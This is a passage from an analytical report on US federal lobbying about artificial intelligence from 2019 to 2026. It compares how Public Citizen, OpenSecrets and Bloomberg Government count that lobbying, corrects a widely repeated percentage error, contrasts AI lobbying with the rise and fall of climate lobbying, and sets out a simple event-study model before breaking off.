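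Federal totals can include state lobbying. The act's definition of lobbying covers only federal work, but companies, trade associations and charities may instead use definitions from tax law, which include lobbying state officials and urging the public to contact legislators. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate don't allow filers who use the tax definitions to subtract those costs. A company that fought California's SB 1047 in 2024 and used the tax definitions would therefore have included the cost in its federal reports, even though the reports might not mention the bill. Each report has a checkbox for the accounting method, which is the first thing to check when a company's spending jumps in the summer of 2024.

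### How the choice of keywords shapes the count

Filers choose from the Clerk of the House's list of nearly eighty general issue areas, which includes tobacco, trucking and religion but not AI. To find AI lobbying, analysts have to search the free text in the specific-issues field and decide which words indicate it.

Cheng and Tanglis searched for "artificial intelligence", "(AI)", "autonomous" and "facial recognition", then removed false matches. In Public Citizen's later report, Tanglis and O'Grady added data centers and a few other terms. Bloomberg Government uses 33 terms, some only loosely connected with AI, such as "smart glasses".

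| Wording in a report | Tanglis and O'Grady | Bloomberg Government |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Listed | Listed |
| Autonomous vehicles | Listed | Listed |
| Data centers | Listed | Not listed |
| Facial recognition | Listed | Not listed |
| GPUs (chips widely used to train AI) | Not listed | Listed |
| Big data | Not listed | Listed |
| Internet of things | Not listed | Listed |

The two Public Citizen reports cover some of the same years, so they offer a rough check on how much the search terms affect the counts. For 2022, the earlier report has 1,552 lobbyist–client pairs (a lobbyist with five clients counts five times), and the later one has 1,672, or 8 percent more. For 2023, they have 2,136 and 2,210 individual lobbyists, a difference of 3 percent. The number of pairs more than doubled between 2022 and 2023 in both reports, so adding data centers to the search did not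 cause the jump.

The choice of search terms matters more in later years and for narrower questions. The number of lobbyists who mentioned data centers rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025. Tanglis and O'Grady counted about 10 percent of their 2025 total, or roughly 360 people, only because of terms other than AI itself. Bloomberg Government's list probably has the opposite effect on growth, making the rise look less steep. People in technology policy were already talking about big data and the internet of things before ChatGPT, so including those terms should raise the figures for the early years. Comparing the two organizations' totals can't settle this, because one counts people and the other counts fees.

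General Motors is probably a false positive in a search for lobbying on AI safety rules. Cheng and Tanglis rank it ninth among AI clients in 2023, with 30 lobbyists. Carmakers and other transportation clients lobbied heavily on self-driving vehicles, which the keyword "autonomous" would catch. Rules for self-driving cars concern road safety and have little to do with testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

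The keyword searches probably miss some AI lobbying by Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. One of its lobbying firms, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, described its work for the company as "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). That phrase contains none of the keywords in either list, yet whether Nvidia may sell AI chips to China was one of the main AI disputes of 2025.

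Bills that combine many subjects can also hide AI lobbying. If a lobbyist lobbied for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws but named only the tax bill that contained it, the report would be inadequate under the guidance, and a keyword search would miss the report.

### New words for old work

When a client first mentions AI in a report, it may have just started lobbying on AI, or it may only have started using the term. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group whose partners include OpenAI and Apple, told Bloomberg Government, "If you've been doing any tech policy lobbying in the past, you've probably rebranded." A firm that had lobbied on algorithms or automated decisions for years could add "artificial intelligence" to its description in 2023 and appear in the data as a new AI lobbyist.

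Relabeling is unlikely to explain everything. In the same article, Greta Joynes, who leads Brownstein's technology practice, said she had not been talking about AI issues two years earlier but now did so every day. By that account, her work itself changed around the end of 2023 or later.

The forms can help distinguish new lobbying on AI from existing work relabeled as AI. If a client's description of its lobbying changes but its lobbyists, bills and agencies stay the same, relabeling is the better explanation. New lobbyists, or a first contact with the Commerce Department, point to new work. Counts of clients whose reports contain an analyst's AI keywords include both.

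### Influence that never reaches a report

TurbineOne, a company that makes AI for defense, works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on how to present its AI message in Washington. Forbes Tate was among the top twenty firms by AI lobbying revenue in 2025, but it has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees don't appear in any federal lobbying report. Bloomberg Government says the total spent on AI influence is impossible to calculate because so much of it goes to advisers and public relations companies.

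Lobbying reports also leave out the cost of placing advertisements that urge voters to contact Congress. Under the act's definition, an organization must report the cost of writing the plan for such a campaign if the plan is part of a federal lobbying effort. But a company could spend far more on the advertisements than on its lobbyists, and its reports would not show it.

Some conversations with the government don't count either. In the executive branch, covered officials are mainly political appointees, White House staff and senior military officers, and most career civil servants are not covered. A company could therefore discuss testing guidance with career scientists at the US AI Safety Institute without making a lobbying contact. Tanglis and O'Grady give an example from energy policy that does not appear in lobbying data either, in which a consulting firm represents the Data Center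 Coalition in the rule-making process of PJM, which runs the electricity market in 13 states and Washington, DC.

A company's name can also stay out of the record when a trade association lobbies for it, because the association is listed as the client. The association has to disclose a member separately only if the member pays more than $5,000 toward the lobbying in a quarter and helps direct it, and even then the association can often list its members on a public website instead. An AI company could therefore pay dues to a group fighting a safety bill months before registering its own lobbyist. Such delays make opposition appear to have started later than it did, which makes the claim that opponents were reacting to safety advocates look stronger than it should.

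## How many organizations have lobbied Washington on AI since 2019

Public Citizen counts 304 organizations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022 and 1,024 in 2025. OpenSecrets uses the same quarterly lobbying reports but counts about 158 and 774. Bloomberg Government calculates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million in 2025 from clients with AI work. All three found a large rise after 2022, but how sudden it looks depends on what they counted.

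The table compares the figures that Tanglis and O'Grady compiled for Public Citizen with those of OpenSecrets. According to the newsletter article *AI Lobby Expands*, OpenSecrets searched the reports for "AI" and "artificial intelligence".

| Year | AI lobbyists (Tanglis and O'Grady) | Clients (Tanglis and O'Grady) | Lobbyist–client pairs (Tanglis and O'Grady) | Organizations (OpenSecrets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
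| 2020 | 1,311 | 315 | 1,669 | – |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 283 | 1,617 | – |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 304 | 1,672 | about 158 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 594 | 3,555 | 458 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 821 | 4,792 | 648 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 1,024 | 6,110 | 774 |

The OpenSecrets figure for 2022, about 158 organizations, is an estimate calculated from ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, which reports 460 organizations for 2023, up more than 190 percent from the year before.

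### Flat until 2022, then a break

Public Citizen's earlier report shows that the number of clients changed little from 2019 to 2022. Cheng and Tanglis, who used a slightly narrower search, found 270 clients in 2019, 297 in 2020, 262 in 2021 and 272 in 2022, before the number doubled in 2023.

The number of AI lobbyists grew by 66 percent in 2023, 40 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025. Growth slowed partly because this measure counts individual lobbyists, and fewer were left to add. By 2025, 26 percent of all federal lobbyists had reported some AI work, up from 11 percent in 2022.

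The number of lobbyist–client pairs rose by 1,237 in 2024 and by 1,318 in 2025. This measure also captures the extra clients that existing AI lobbyists take on, and it shows AI lobbying growing slightly more in 2025. The 15 percent figure is therefore not a reliable guide to whether opponents relaxed after the veto of SB 1047 and the end of Biden's order.

The average client had 5.5 AI lobbyists in 2022 and about six in each year since, so nearly all the growth in AI lobbyists after 2023 came from more organizations lobbying on AI. Some of the largest teams shrank or stayed the same size. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 64 AI lobbyists in 2023 and 51 in 2025, and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had 42 in both years.

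Many of the people newly counted as AI lobbyists were probably already lobbying on other subjects. The total number of federal lobbyists rose by 250 in 2023, according to the OpenSecrets totals that Tanglis and O'Grady use, while the number of AI lobbyists rose by 878. The difference isn't an exact count of existing lobbyists who took up AI, because newcomers also replace lobbyists who leave.

Bloomberg Government's dollar totals also rise steeply. Lobbying firms took in almost $420 million from clients with AI work between 2019 and 2025, nearly $300 million of it from 2023 on. That leaves about $120 million for 2019 to 2022, or $30 million a year. Subtraction also gives about $170 million for 2023 and 2024 combined, or $85 million a year. The early average is probably a little high, since the search also covered older terms such as "big data".

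Fees kept rising in 2025, reaching a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. Bloomberg Government had earlier counted almost $92 million for the first three quarters, or about $31 million a quarter.

### Why the counts for one year differ

Counts for 2023 alone include 451, 458, 460, 566 and 594 organizations, 2,136 or 2,210 lobbyists, and 3,410 or 3,555 pairs. These figures could all be correct.

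The three lowest figures all come from OpenSecrets. They differ slightly, about as much as one would expect from late or corrected filings and from analysts cleaning up duplicate names.

Both client counts, 566 and 594, come from Public Citizen. The later search also covered data centers, which could plausibly account for most of the difference. Tanglis and O'Grady count 74 more individual lobbyists for 2023 than Cheng and Tanglis do, and they also count 74 lobbyists who mentioned data centers that year. The exact match is probably a coincidence, since some of those 74 must also have mentioned AI.

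The gap between Public Citizen's and OpenSecrets' counts is much larger, and it matters for the history before ChatGPT. OpenSecrets counted 158 organizations in 2022, about half of Public Citizen's 304. In 2023 its count was 77 percent of Public Citizen's, and the ratio has stayed close to that. Public Citizen also counts clients whose reports mention self-driving cars, facial recognition or data centers but not AI by name, and such clients made up much of the older lobby. The size of the increase in 2023 therefore depends on which count is used. The number of organizations lobbying on AI by name nearly tripled that year, while Public Citizen's broader count slightly less than doubled.

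Public Citizen also merges some subsidiaries with their parents, counting Waymo's lobbying as Google's and Red Hat's as IBM's. This lowers its client count, so the broader search must add more organizations than the difference between the totals.

Misspelled names can inflate a count of lobbyists. ProPublica, a news organization with its own lobbying database, warns that a lobbyist whose name is spelled two ways may appear twice. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists two people named James whose surnames differ by one letter, and they are probably the same person. Such errors probably have little effect on a trend, since there is no reason to think they became much more common after 2022.

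The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that more than 500 organizations had lobbied the Trump administration and Congress on AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*. Reports then existed only for the first half of the year, so the figure is compatible with OpenSecrets' count of 774 for all of 2025 and does not show a fall from 648 in 2024.

### The 141 percent error

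OpenSecrets counted 458 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024, an increase of 41 percent. A TechCrunch article, *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), gave the same totals but reported the increase as 141 percent. That widely repeated figure is wrong because 648 is 141 percent of 458.

Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* repeated the figure and also reported that AI companies had raised their federal lobbying spending by the same 141 percent. OpenSecrets' totals of 458 and 648 count organizations, including universities and nonprofits, so they cannot support any statement about spending.

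The mistake matters for timing because it makes 2024, the year California's legislature debated SB 1047, look like a second surge almost as large as the one in 2023. Growth actually slowed sharply in 2024, and it slowed again to 19 percent in 2025.

ABC News reported that the number of organizations "grew slightly" from 460 in 2023 to 462 in 2024, but this understates the growth because the second figure covers only part of the year. *AI Lobby Expands*, which also relied on OpenSecrets' data, reported a jump of more than 20 percent in the first half of 2024. A third article based on the same dataset reported that AI lobbying had more than doubled.

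Public Citizen's own 2026 report contains a smaller error of this kind. The web version gives the growth in data center lobbyists since 2022 as 449 percent, and the PDF gives 497 percent. The number of lobbyists rose from 68 to 406, so the PDF is right.

### How much of the 2023 rise came before Biden's order

Tanglis and O'Grady chart their numbers by quarter but print only the yearly totals, so the best quarterly figures for 2023 are in OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall*. It gives the number of organizations that lobbied on AI in each of the first three quarters.

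| Quarter of 2023 | Organizations lobbying on AI | Change from the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 129 | – |
| April to June | 235 | up 82 percent |
| July to September | 323 | up 37 percent |

More than 350 different organizations lobbied on AI in the first nine months of 2023, before President Biden signed his executive order at the end of October. The total was about 158 for all of 2022 and 458 for all of 2023. At least 192 of the 300 organizations added between the two years, or 64 percent, were lobbying before the order. The true share is probably higher, because some organizations that first appeared in the fourth quarter must have started in October, while the order was still a draft.

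The 64 percent is based on a yearly total, which can only go up as the months pass, so most of any year's organizations will have appeared by September even if the pace never changes. The number active in each quarter doesn't have this problem, and it rose by 106 in the spring and by 88 in the summer.

OpenSecrets published the article before the reports for October to December were due, but its yearly total limits how much the number of organizations could have risen in that quarter. Only 458 organizations lobbied on AI at any time in 2023, so the largest possible increase from the third quarter is 135, which would require all 458 to have been active in the fourth. To exceed the spring's increase of 106, at least 430 would have had to be active. That is possible but unlikely, so the biggest quarterly jump of 2023 probably came about six months before the order.

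It also came before the White House secured the voluntary commitments of July 21. But the Senate hearing and the extinction-risk statement both came in May, during the same quarter, and GPT-4 had been released in March. Quarterly totals cannot show which of these events mattered.

AI developers played only a small part in this early rise. OpenAI reported no lobbying in the first nine months of 2023, and Anthropic spent $210,000. Of the 451 organizations in an early version of the 2023 count, 334 lobbied on AI for the first time that year, according to a TIME article that Espiritdescali reposted on a discussion forum.

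The bills that the largest technology companies named in their 2023 reports had little to do with severe risks. OpenSecrets found that Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied on a bill to label AI-generated media, and that Google and Microsoft also lobbied on one to create an advisory commission. Universities including Harvard, Princeton and Stanford lobbied on the CREATE AI Act, which would fund shared computing tools and data for researchers. Anthropic supported that bill and asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards.

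In Cheng and Tanglis's data for 2023, 97 percent of lobbyist–client pairs reported contacting the Senate and 33 percent the White House. Only 17 percent reported contacting the Commerce Department, which Biden's order put in charge of the reporting requirement for powerful models.

### Who the clients are

Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 lobbyist–client pairs in 2025, or 82 percent. Unions, universities, advocacy organizations and other non-corporate clients accounted for the remaining 1,094. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

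The corporate share was slightly higher in 2023, when Cheng and Tanglis put it at 85 percent of 3,410 pairs. The other 510 or so pairs were non-corporate, and their number roughly doubled over the next two years, while corporate pairs grew by about 73 percent. The two reports use different methods, and a difference of a few points in the corporate share is weak evidence. Still, there is no sign in the figures that companies were crowding out everyone else during the years when opposition to AI safety is supposed to have formed.

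Software and services is the largest industry among the corporate clients, with 200 clients and 1,448 pairs. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* incorrectly describes this as 30 percent of all AI lobbyists. The 1,448 are pairs, not people, and they make up 24 percent of all pairs and 29 percent of corporate pairs, so the 30 percent figure must leave out at least the non-corporate clients.

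The category also doesn't correspond to the companies that build AI. Tanglis and O'Grady used a standard stock market classification that puts Meta and Google under media and entertainment, a group with 434 pairs that also includes Netflix and News Corp. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, is under financial services, which had 382 pairs. Intuit and Adobe are under software, though neither is mainly an AI developer.

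Outside technology, clients with about 30 or more AI lobbyists in 2025 included the medical device maker Medtronic, the main drug industry association and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric utilities. The defense industry had 57 clients and 259 pairs. Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, had 35 lobbyists.

Data centers are a growing part of the total. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of lobbyists who mentioned them rose by 253, while the total number of AI lobbyists rose by 469. The overlap is uncertain because some of the 253 had already been lobbying on AI under another heading. But as much as half of the growth could involve electricity, land and construction, where AI safety rules are barely relevant.

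The corporate and non-corporate shares don't show how many organizations were on each side of the dispute over AI safety. The recording industry's copyright lobbyists count as corporate, for example. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, which also has copyrights to protect, paid registered lobbying firms more in 2025 than Apple or Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government. An association of academic publishers hired its first Washington firm for this purpose at the end of 2025. These groups want stricter rules for AI, but for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

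Among the non-corporate clients, the American Civil Liberties Union lobbied in 2023 on six bills to regulate AI. One was the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to assess the effects of automated decisions on housing, credit and education. AARP, which represents older Americans, and the National Fair Housing Alliance lobbied against discrimination by AI systems. Microsoft and the Chamber of Commerce also lobbied on the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

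The data also include groups that lobbied for safety rules, such as the Center for AI Policy, whose registered lobbyists had earlier worked for members of Congress from both parties. Any new safety group that hires a lobbyist increases the number of AI clients, so safety groups account for part of the rise that people cite as a reaction to the safety movement.

### What AI companies spent up to late 2026

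A full count of the organizations that lobbied on AI in 2026 won't be available until the reports due in January 2027 are filed. Lobbying spending by the leading companies is available through September 2026. AI developers spend most of that money on lobbying about AI, but Meta and Amazon also lobby on many other issues.

OpenAI and Anthropic spent almost nothing on lobbying at first. The table's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the TechCrunch article. OpenAI's 2025 total comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The 2026 figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting.

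| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | nearly $3 million | less than $3.53 million |
| First half of 2026 | $2.22 million | $3.53 million |

The upper limit on Anthropic's 2025 lobbying spending follows from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), which reported that the company had spent more in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The sharpest change came in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent 333 percent more than a year earlier and OpenAI spent 82 percent more, according to *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) by Issue One, a group that campaigns to limit the influence of money in politics.

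The older technology companies spend far more, but their spending has hardly grown. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $55.5 million in the first nine months of 2023, an average of $18.5 million a quarter, according to OpenSecrets. Their combined spending was $18.3 million in the third quarter of 2025, based on Axios' figures, and $19.6 million in the fourth, based on those in Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

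If these five companies shifted more of their lobbying to AI after 2023, they did so largely within their existing budgets. Total spending would therefore be a poor measure of whether Meta or Google reacted to any safety bill.

Figures for the same company can conflict. The Financial Times put Google's spending at about $6.5 million for the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in previous years. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* gives $5.3 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the second quarter alone. Issue One most likely included subsidiaries or outside firms that the newspaper left out.

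A similar problem affects the latest total for the AI companies. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, up 23 percent from the previous quarter and 61 percent from the year before. That quarterly increase implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the amounts Issue One lists for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added outside firms' fees to company totals that already included them. Spending was almost certainly still rising in the autumn of 2026, but $7.5 million is probably too high.

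Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the lobbying reports don't support a statement that broad. POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight. Anthropic, which outspent OpenAI in each of the first two quarters of 2026, lobbied in the second on subjects including AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity. Its report doesn't give its positions, but it would be a mistake to count all of its spending as opposition to AI safety.

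## Separating organized opposition from ordinary industry growth

To conclude from the growth of AI lobbying that safety advocates provoked it, one has to accept four premises:

1. Lobbying on AI rose.
2. It rose after safety advocates made policy gains.
3. The new lobbyists worked against those gains.
4. Lobbying would have risen much less without the gains.

Federal counts clearly show that lobbying on AI rose, and they give some support to the view that opposition followed policy gains. The number of AI clients in Public Citizen's data grew by 720 between 2022 and 2025, and 430 of that increase came after 2023, so most of the growth followed President Biden's executive order of October 2023. But a number that rises every year will be higher after almost any event, and many organizations had started earlier. Izaguirre's *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* reports that the Chamber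 of Commerce, the American Medical Association and the Business Roundtable were already lobbying on AI by June 2023, before any policy gain.

The counts don't show which side the new lobbyists were on, because the federal form has no field for that. The last premise depends on how much lobbying would have grown during an AI boom without Biden's order or California's SB 1047, which can only be estimated.

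Evidence about individual companies is enough to test the claim that a few of them hired lobbyists because of SB 1047. National totals can neither prove nor refute it, but they matter for the broader claim that the AI lobby as a whole grew because safety advocates were winning.

### The growth of lobbying in general explains little

The simplest estimate assumes that the share of federal lobbyists working on AI would have stayed constant. In 2022, 1,332 of 12,663 federal lobbyists, or 10.5 percent, reported some work on AI, according to Tanglis and O'Grady's figures. The table applies that share to later years.

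| Year | All federal lobbyists | AI lobbyists expected at the 2022 share | AI lobbyists counted | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12,663 | 1,332 | 1,332 | 0 |
| 2023 | 12,913 | about 1,360 | 2,210 | about 850 |
| 2024 | 13,028 | about 1,370 | 3,101 | about 1,730 |
| 2025 | 13,699 | about 1,440 | 3,570 | about 2,130 |

Growth in lobbying as a whole accounts for only about 110 of the 2,238 AI lobbyists added by 2025. The base year makes little difference, since using the 2020 share of 11.4 percent would still leave about 2,010 AI lobbyists in 2025 beyond the number that overall growth explains.

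The excess of 2,130 includes everyone who has started lobbying on AI since ChatGPT took off, for whatever reason, because the baseline holds AI's share at its level just before then. It therefore doesn't measure the size of the opposition.

Many of the lobbying reports that mentioned AI came from businesses with a new interest in the technology. Axios (2023) reported that organizations mentioning AI in their filings for the third quarter of 2023 included Coca-Cola, Nike and the major leagues in soccer, baseball, football, basketball and hockey. A reporting requirement for developers of the largest models would have affected few, if any, of them.

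Others were already lobbying in Washington on something else. The number of federal lobbyists who reported no AI work fell by about 1,200 between 2022 and 2025. Some existing lobbyists took on new work, and some only changed their wording. They had good reason to do so, since the word "AI" makes a lot of people in Congress jump, as Mike Hettinger, who runs a lobbying firm, told Bloomberg Government. Keenan Austin Reed, chief executive of the lobbying firm Alpine Group, said in another Bloomberg Government article, "There is no such thing as an AI client." Reed meant that every client now has AI somewhere in its business. If so, the share of lobbyists who mention AI will keep rising toward 100 percent whether or not there is a safety movement to oppose.

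Other companies lobby on AI because they want government money. One report in the lobbying database of the U.S. Senate (2024) lists its entire subject as "Government programs relating to artificial intelligence" and names the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the federal budget, among the bodies contacted. Palantir, which makes surveillance and defense software, had 16 AI lobbyists in 2025 and won $1 billion in federal contracts that year, according to Tanglis and O'Grady.

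A few of the new clients want stricter rules. Bria AI, an Israeli company represented by a Washington lobbying firm, has endorsed a Senate bill that would let people sue AI companies over harm their systems cause.

The 2,130 also include opponents of safety rules. But the same lobbyist may seek a contract for one client and oppose a liability clause for another, or do both for one client in a single meeting, so opposition can't be measured by subtracting the lobbying done for other reasons.

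### Growth of the AI industry might explain all of it

Total lobbying is a poor baseline for AI lobbying because the AI industry grew far faster than lobbying as a whole. A fairer baseline would assume that the number of AI lobbyists rises in proportion to the size of the AI industry. That number was 2.68 times as high in 2025 as in 2022, so industry growth of 39 percent a year would account for the entire increase.

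Whether the industry grew that fast depends on the measure, and by stock market value it grew much faster. Nvidia was worth about $360 billion at the end of 2022 and $4.4 trillion when Bloomberg Government published its analysis of 2025 lobbying, roughly twelve times as much. If the number of AI lobbyists had also grown twelvefold, it would have reached about 16,000, more than the total number of federal lobbyists.

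Lobbying doesn't grow in proportion to share prices. Share prices reflect investors' hopes about future profits, and a company that doubles in size rarely needs twice as many lobbyists. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft barely changed their combined lobbying spending between 2023 and 2025, during the boom.

A much weaker link between Nvidia's value and the number of AI lobbyists would still be enough to explain the increase, though. Nvidia's value went through about 3.6 doublings. Ordinary growth would explain the whole increase if each doubling brought 31 percent more AI lobbyists, but only about a quarter of it if each brought 10 percent more. The lobbying reports contain no evidence for one rate over the other.

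Revenue would be a better measure than share price, but estimates vary with what counts as AI. The forecasts that Bloomberg Government cites in its coverage of AI lobbying range from $1.8 trillion a year for generative AI by 2032 to a United Nations figure of $4.8 trillion for the whole AI market by 2033. Such forecasts may themselves affect lobbying, since companies lobby over expected profits as well as current ones. A firm with no AI revenue in 2023 could still have had a sound commercial reason to hire an AI lobbyist.

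### Climate lobbying rose and fell with the chance of a law

Fixed baselines fail partly because the AI industry has only grown. Climate policy is a more useful comparison because the threat of federal legislation came and went. In *The climate lobby* (2018), the sociologist Robert Brulle measured what clients spent on climate lobbying in the United States from 2000 to 2016.

Brulle used the same disclosure forms as analysts of AI lobbying and also began with a keyword search. The search used twelve terms, including "global warming", "cap and trade", "fuel economy" and "Keystone" (a disputed oil pipeline), and found 64,162 reports. For each year, Brulle calculated the share of each sector's reports that matched the search and counted that share of the sector's lobbying spending as climate lobbying. If a tenth of the reports from electric utilities matched, a tenth of the utilities' spending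 counted.

This method is better than adding up everything the matching organizations spent, as OpenSecrets did for AI in 2023. But it still assumes that a lobbying report on climate reflects as much spending as a report on any other issue, and a big fight over a climate bill probably costs more.

| Congress | Hearings on climate | Climate bills introduced | Climate lobbying, in 2016 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
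| 2001–2002 | 18 | 64 | $58.1 million |
| 2003–2004 | 7 | 80 | $57.7 million |
| 2005–2006 | 20 | 100 | $92.5 million |
| 2007–2008 | 157 | 124 | $442.8 million |
| 2009–2010 | 107 | 248 | $715.5 million |
| 2011–2012 | 41 | 114 | $315.3 million |
| 2013–2014 | 53 | 234 | $228.9 million |
| 2015–2016 | 51 | 92 | $153.8 million |

Spending on climate lobbying peaked in 2009 and 2010, when Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress and the House passed a major climate bill. Republicans then won the House, a climate law became very unlikely, and spending in the next Congress was 56 percent lower. Changes in overall lobbying explain little of this swing, because climate's share of all lobbying money also rose and fell, from no more than 2 percent before 2007 to over 9 percent in 2009 and around 3 percent by the end of the period studied.

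Bills' chances of passing are a much better guide to lobbying spending than the number of bills. Members introduced 234 climate bills in 2013 and 2014, nearly as many as at the peak, but clients spent less than a third as much. Brulle attributes the drop to divided government, which made the bills symbolic and left few organizations willing to pay to fight them.

Brulle calls the comparison with events in Congress "primarily anecdotal", and it rests on eight data points. The steepest rise in spending also came a little too early to fit the theory. Spending grew almost fivefold in 2007 and 2008, when George W. Bush was still president and a strict climate law had poor prospects, so companies may have been preparing for a change of government. Some of the money in 2009 probably had another purpose, because that year's economic stimulus included large sums for clean energy, and lobbying for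 a share of them would have matched the search.

The study also doesn't measure opposition. Brulle didn't record clients' positions, and earlier research reviewed in the article shows why inferring them from a client's industry would produce errors. Power companies with a lot of natural gas lobbied for climate legislation in 2009 and 2010, while those with a lot of coal lobbied against it. Some corporations belonged to both a coalition that supported a climate law and one that opposed it. The political scientist Jacob Grumbach regards their support as a hedge, a way to get a tolerable law if they couldn't prevent one. They stopped lobbying for legislation as soon as the threat had passed. AI companies that endorse a federal standard while fighting state laws could be hedging in the same way, and neither Brulle's method nor a count of AI lobbyists would reveal it.

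### AI lobbying kept growing when the federal threat receded

AI had a similar turning point in January 2025, when President Trump took office with a Republican Congress and revoked Biden's order on his first day. The number of AI clients still rose by 25 percent in 2025, and the number of lobbyist–client pairs rose by 28 percent. If fear of federal safety rules had been the main reason for AI lobbying, it should have dropped as climate lobbying did after 2010.

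That is fairly strong evidence against the idea that most AI lobbying was a response to federal safety rules, but defenders of that idea have some replies.

One explanation for the federal lobbying of 2025 is that the threat of regulation had moved to the states and companies were reacting to the progress of safety bills there. California and New York were still considering such bills, and a company that wanted to stop many state legislatures at once would ask Congress to preempt them. Greta Joynes, the technology lobbyist at Brownstein, told Bloomberg Government that clients were choosing to work at the federal level while "playing Whac-a-Mole at the state level".

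This must be true of some clients, since Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium on state AI laws a priority, but it is harder to believe of a thousand clients. Lobbying firms' fees jumped in the fourth quarter of 2025, when Trump issued the order against state AI laws. But lawmakers were also deciding that autumn whether the annual defense bill should limit sales of AI chips to China, and chip makers had billions of dollars at stake. Climate politics gives another reason for doubt, since climate lobbying in Washington collapsed after 2010 even though California had had its own climate law since 2006.

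Another reply is that having political allies in power made lobbying more worthwhile. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, became the first outsider that senior White House officials regularly called about technology policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). The firm paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024. This fits Meyer and Staggenborg's theory, in which political allies are one of three conditions for a countermovement. But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that the safety movement's successes were the cause, because the extra money came after the movement's biggest federal loss. And if lobbying should rise whether safety advocates win or lose, no lobbying figure could count against the theory.

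I find a third reply more persuasive. Utilities and oil companies were mature businesses in 2010, so a drop in their lobbying on one subject was easy to see. AI was booming in 2025, so total lobbying could have risen that year even if lobbying against safety rules fell by half, because lobbying on data centers, chips and contracts could have grown by more. The rise-and-fall test therefore needs figures for lobbying on safety rules alone.

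### Why an event study fails on national totals

An event study compares activity just before and just after a dated event. Economists use it to separate the effect of an event from a trend that was already under way. For AI lobbying, the simplest version is

$$Y_t = \alpha + \delta t + \beta\,\text{After}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The terms mean the following:

- *Y* is the number of organizations lobbying on AI in quarter *t*.
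- *α* is the level at the start.
- *δ* is how many organizations ordinary growth adds each quarter.
- *After* is 0 before the event and 1 from the quarter of the event onward.
- *β* is the jump that comes with the event, which is what the analyst wants to know.
- *ε* is whatever the other terms miss.

Biden's order came in the fourth quarter of 2023. OpenSecrets counted 129, 235 and 323 organizations lobbying on AI in the first three quarters of that year, and a straight line fitted to those counts predicts 423 for the fourth. The fourth-quarter count can't exceed the year's total of 458, so *β*, the excess over the trend, is at most 35.

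If the data start in 2022 instead, the prediction for late 2023 is no more than 158, because about 158 organizations lobbied on AI in all of 2022 and the older data suggest that the trend was flat. If the fourth quarter only matched the summer's 323, *β* is at least 165. The order seems to have either added almost no organizations or doubled the size of the lobby, depending on where the data begin.

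The difference comes from ChatGPT. The trend before its release is a poor predictor of the trend after it, so an analyst who uses the earlier trend as a baseline will mistake growth that ChatGPT set off for an effect of the order.

Lobbying in anticipation of the order pushes the estimate the other way. Some of the lobbyists in Cheng and Tanglis's count of White House contacts were probably working on the order before Biden signed it. They were responding to the prospect of safety rules, but the equation includes their work in the trend before the event, which makes *δ* larger and *β* smaller. Even if an order caused a great deal of lobbying, *β* could be zero if all of it came before the signing.

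So the measured jump equals the reaction after the event, plus any growth from ChatGPT that the trend misses, minus the anticipation that the trend wrongly includes. We can't separate these three quantities using national totals alone, and more quarters of the same totals wouldn't help.

What would help is a second group that went through the same boom without facing the same safety rule:

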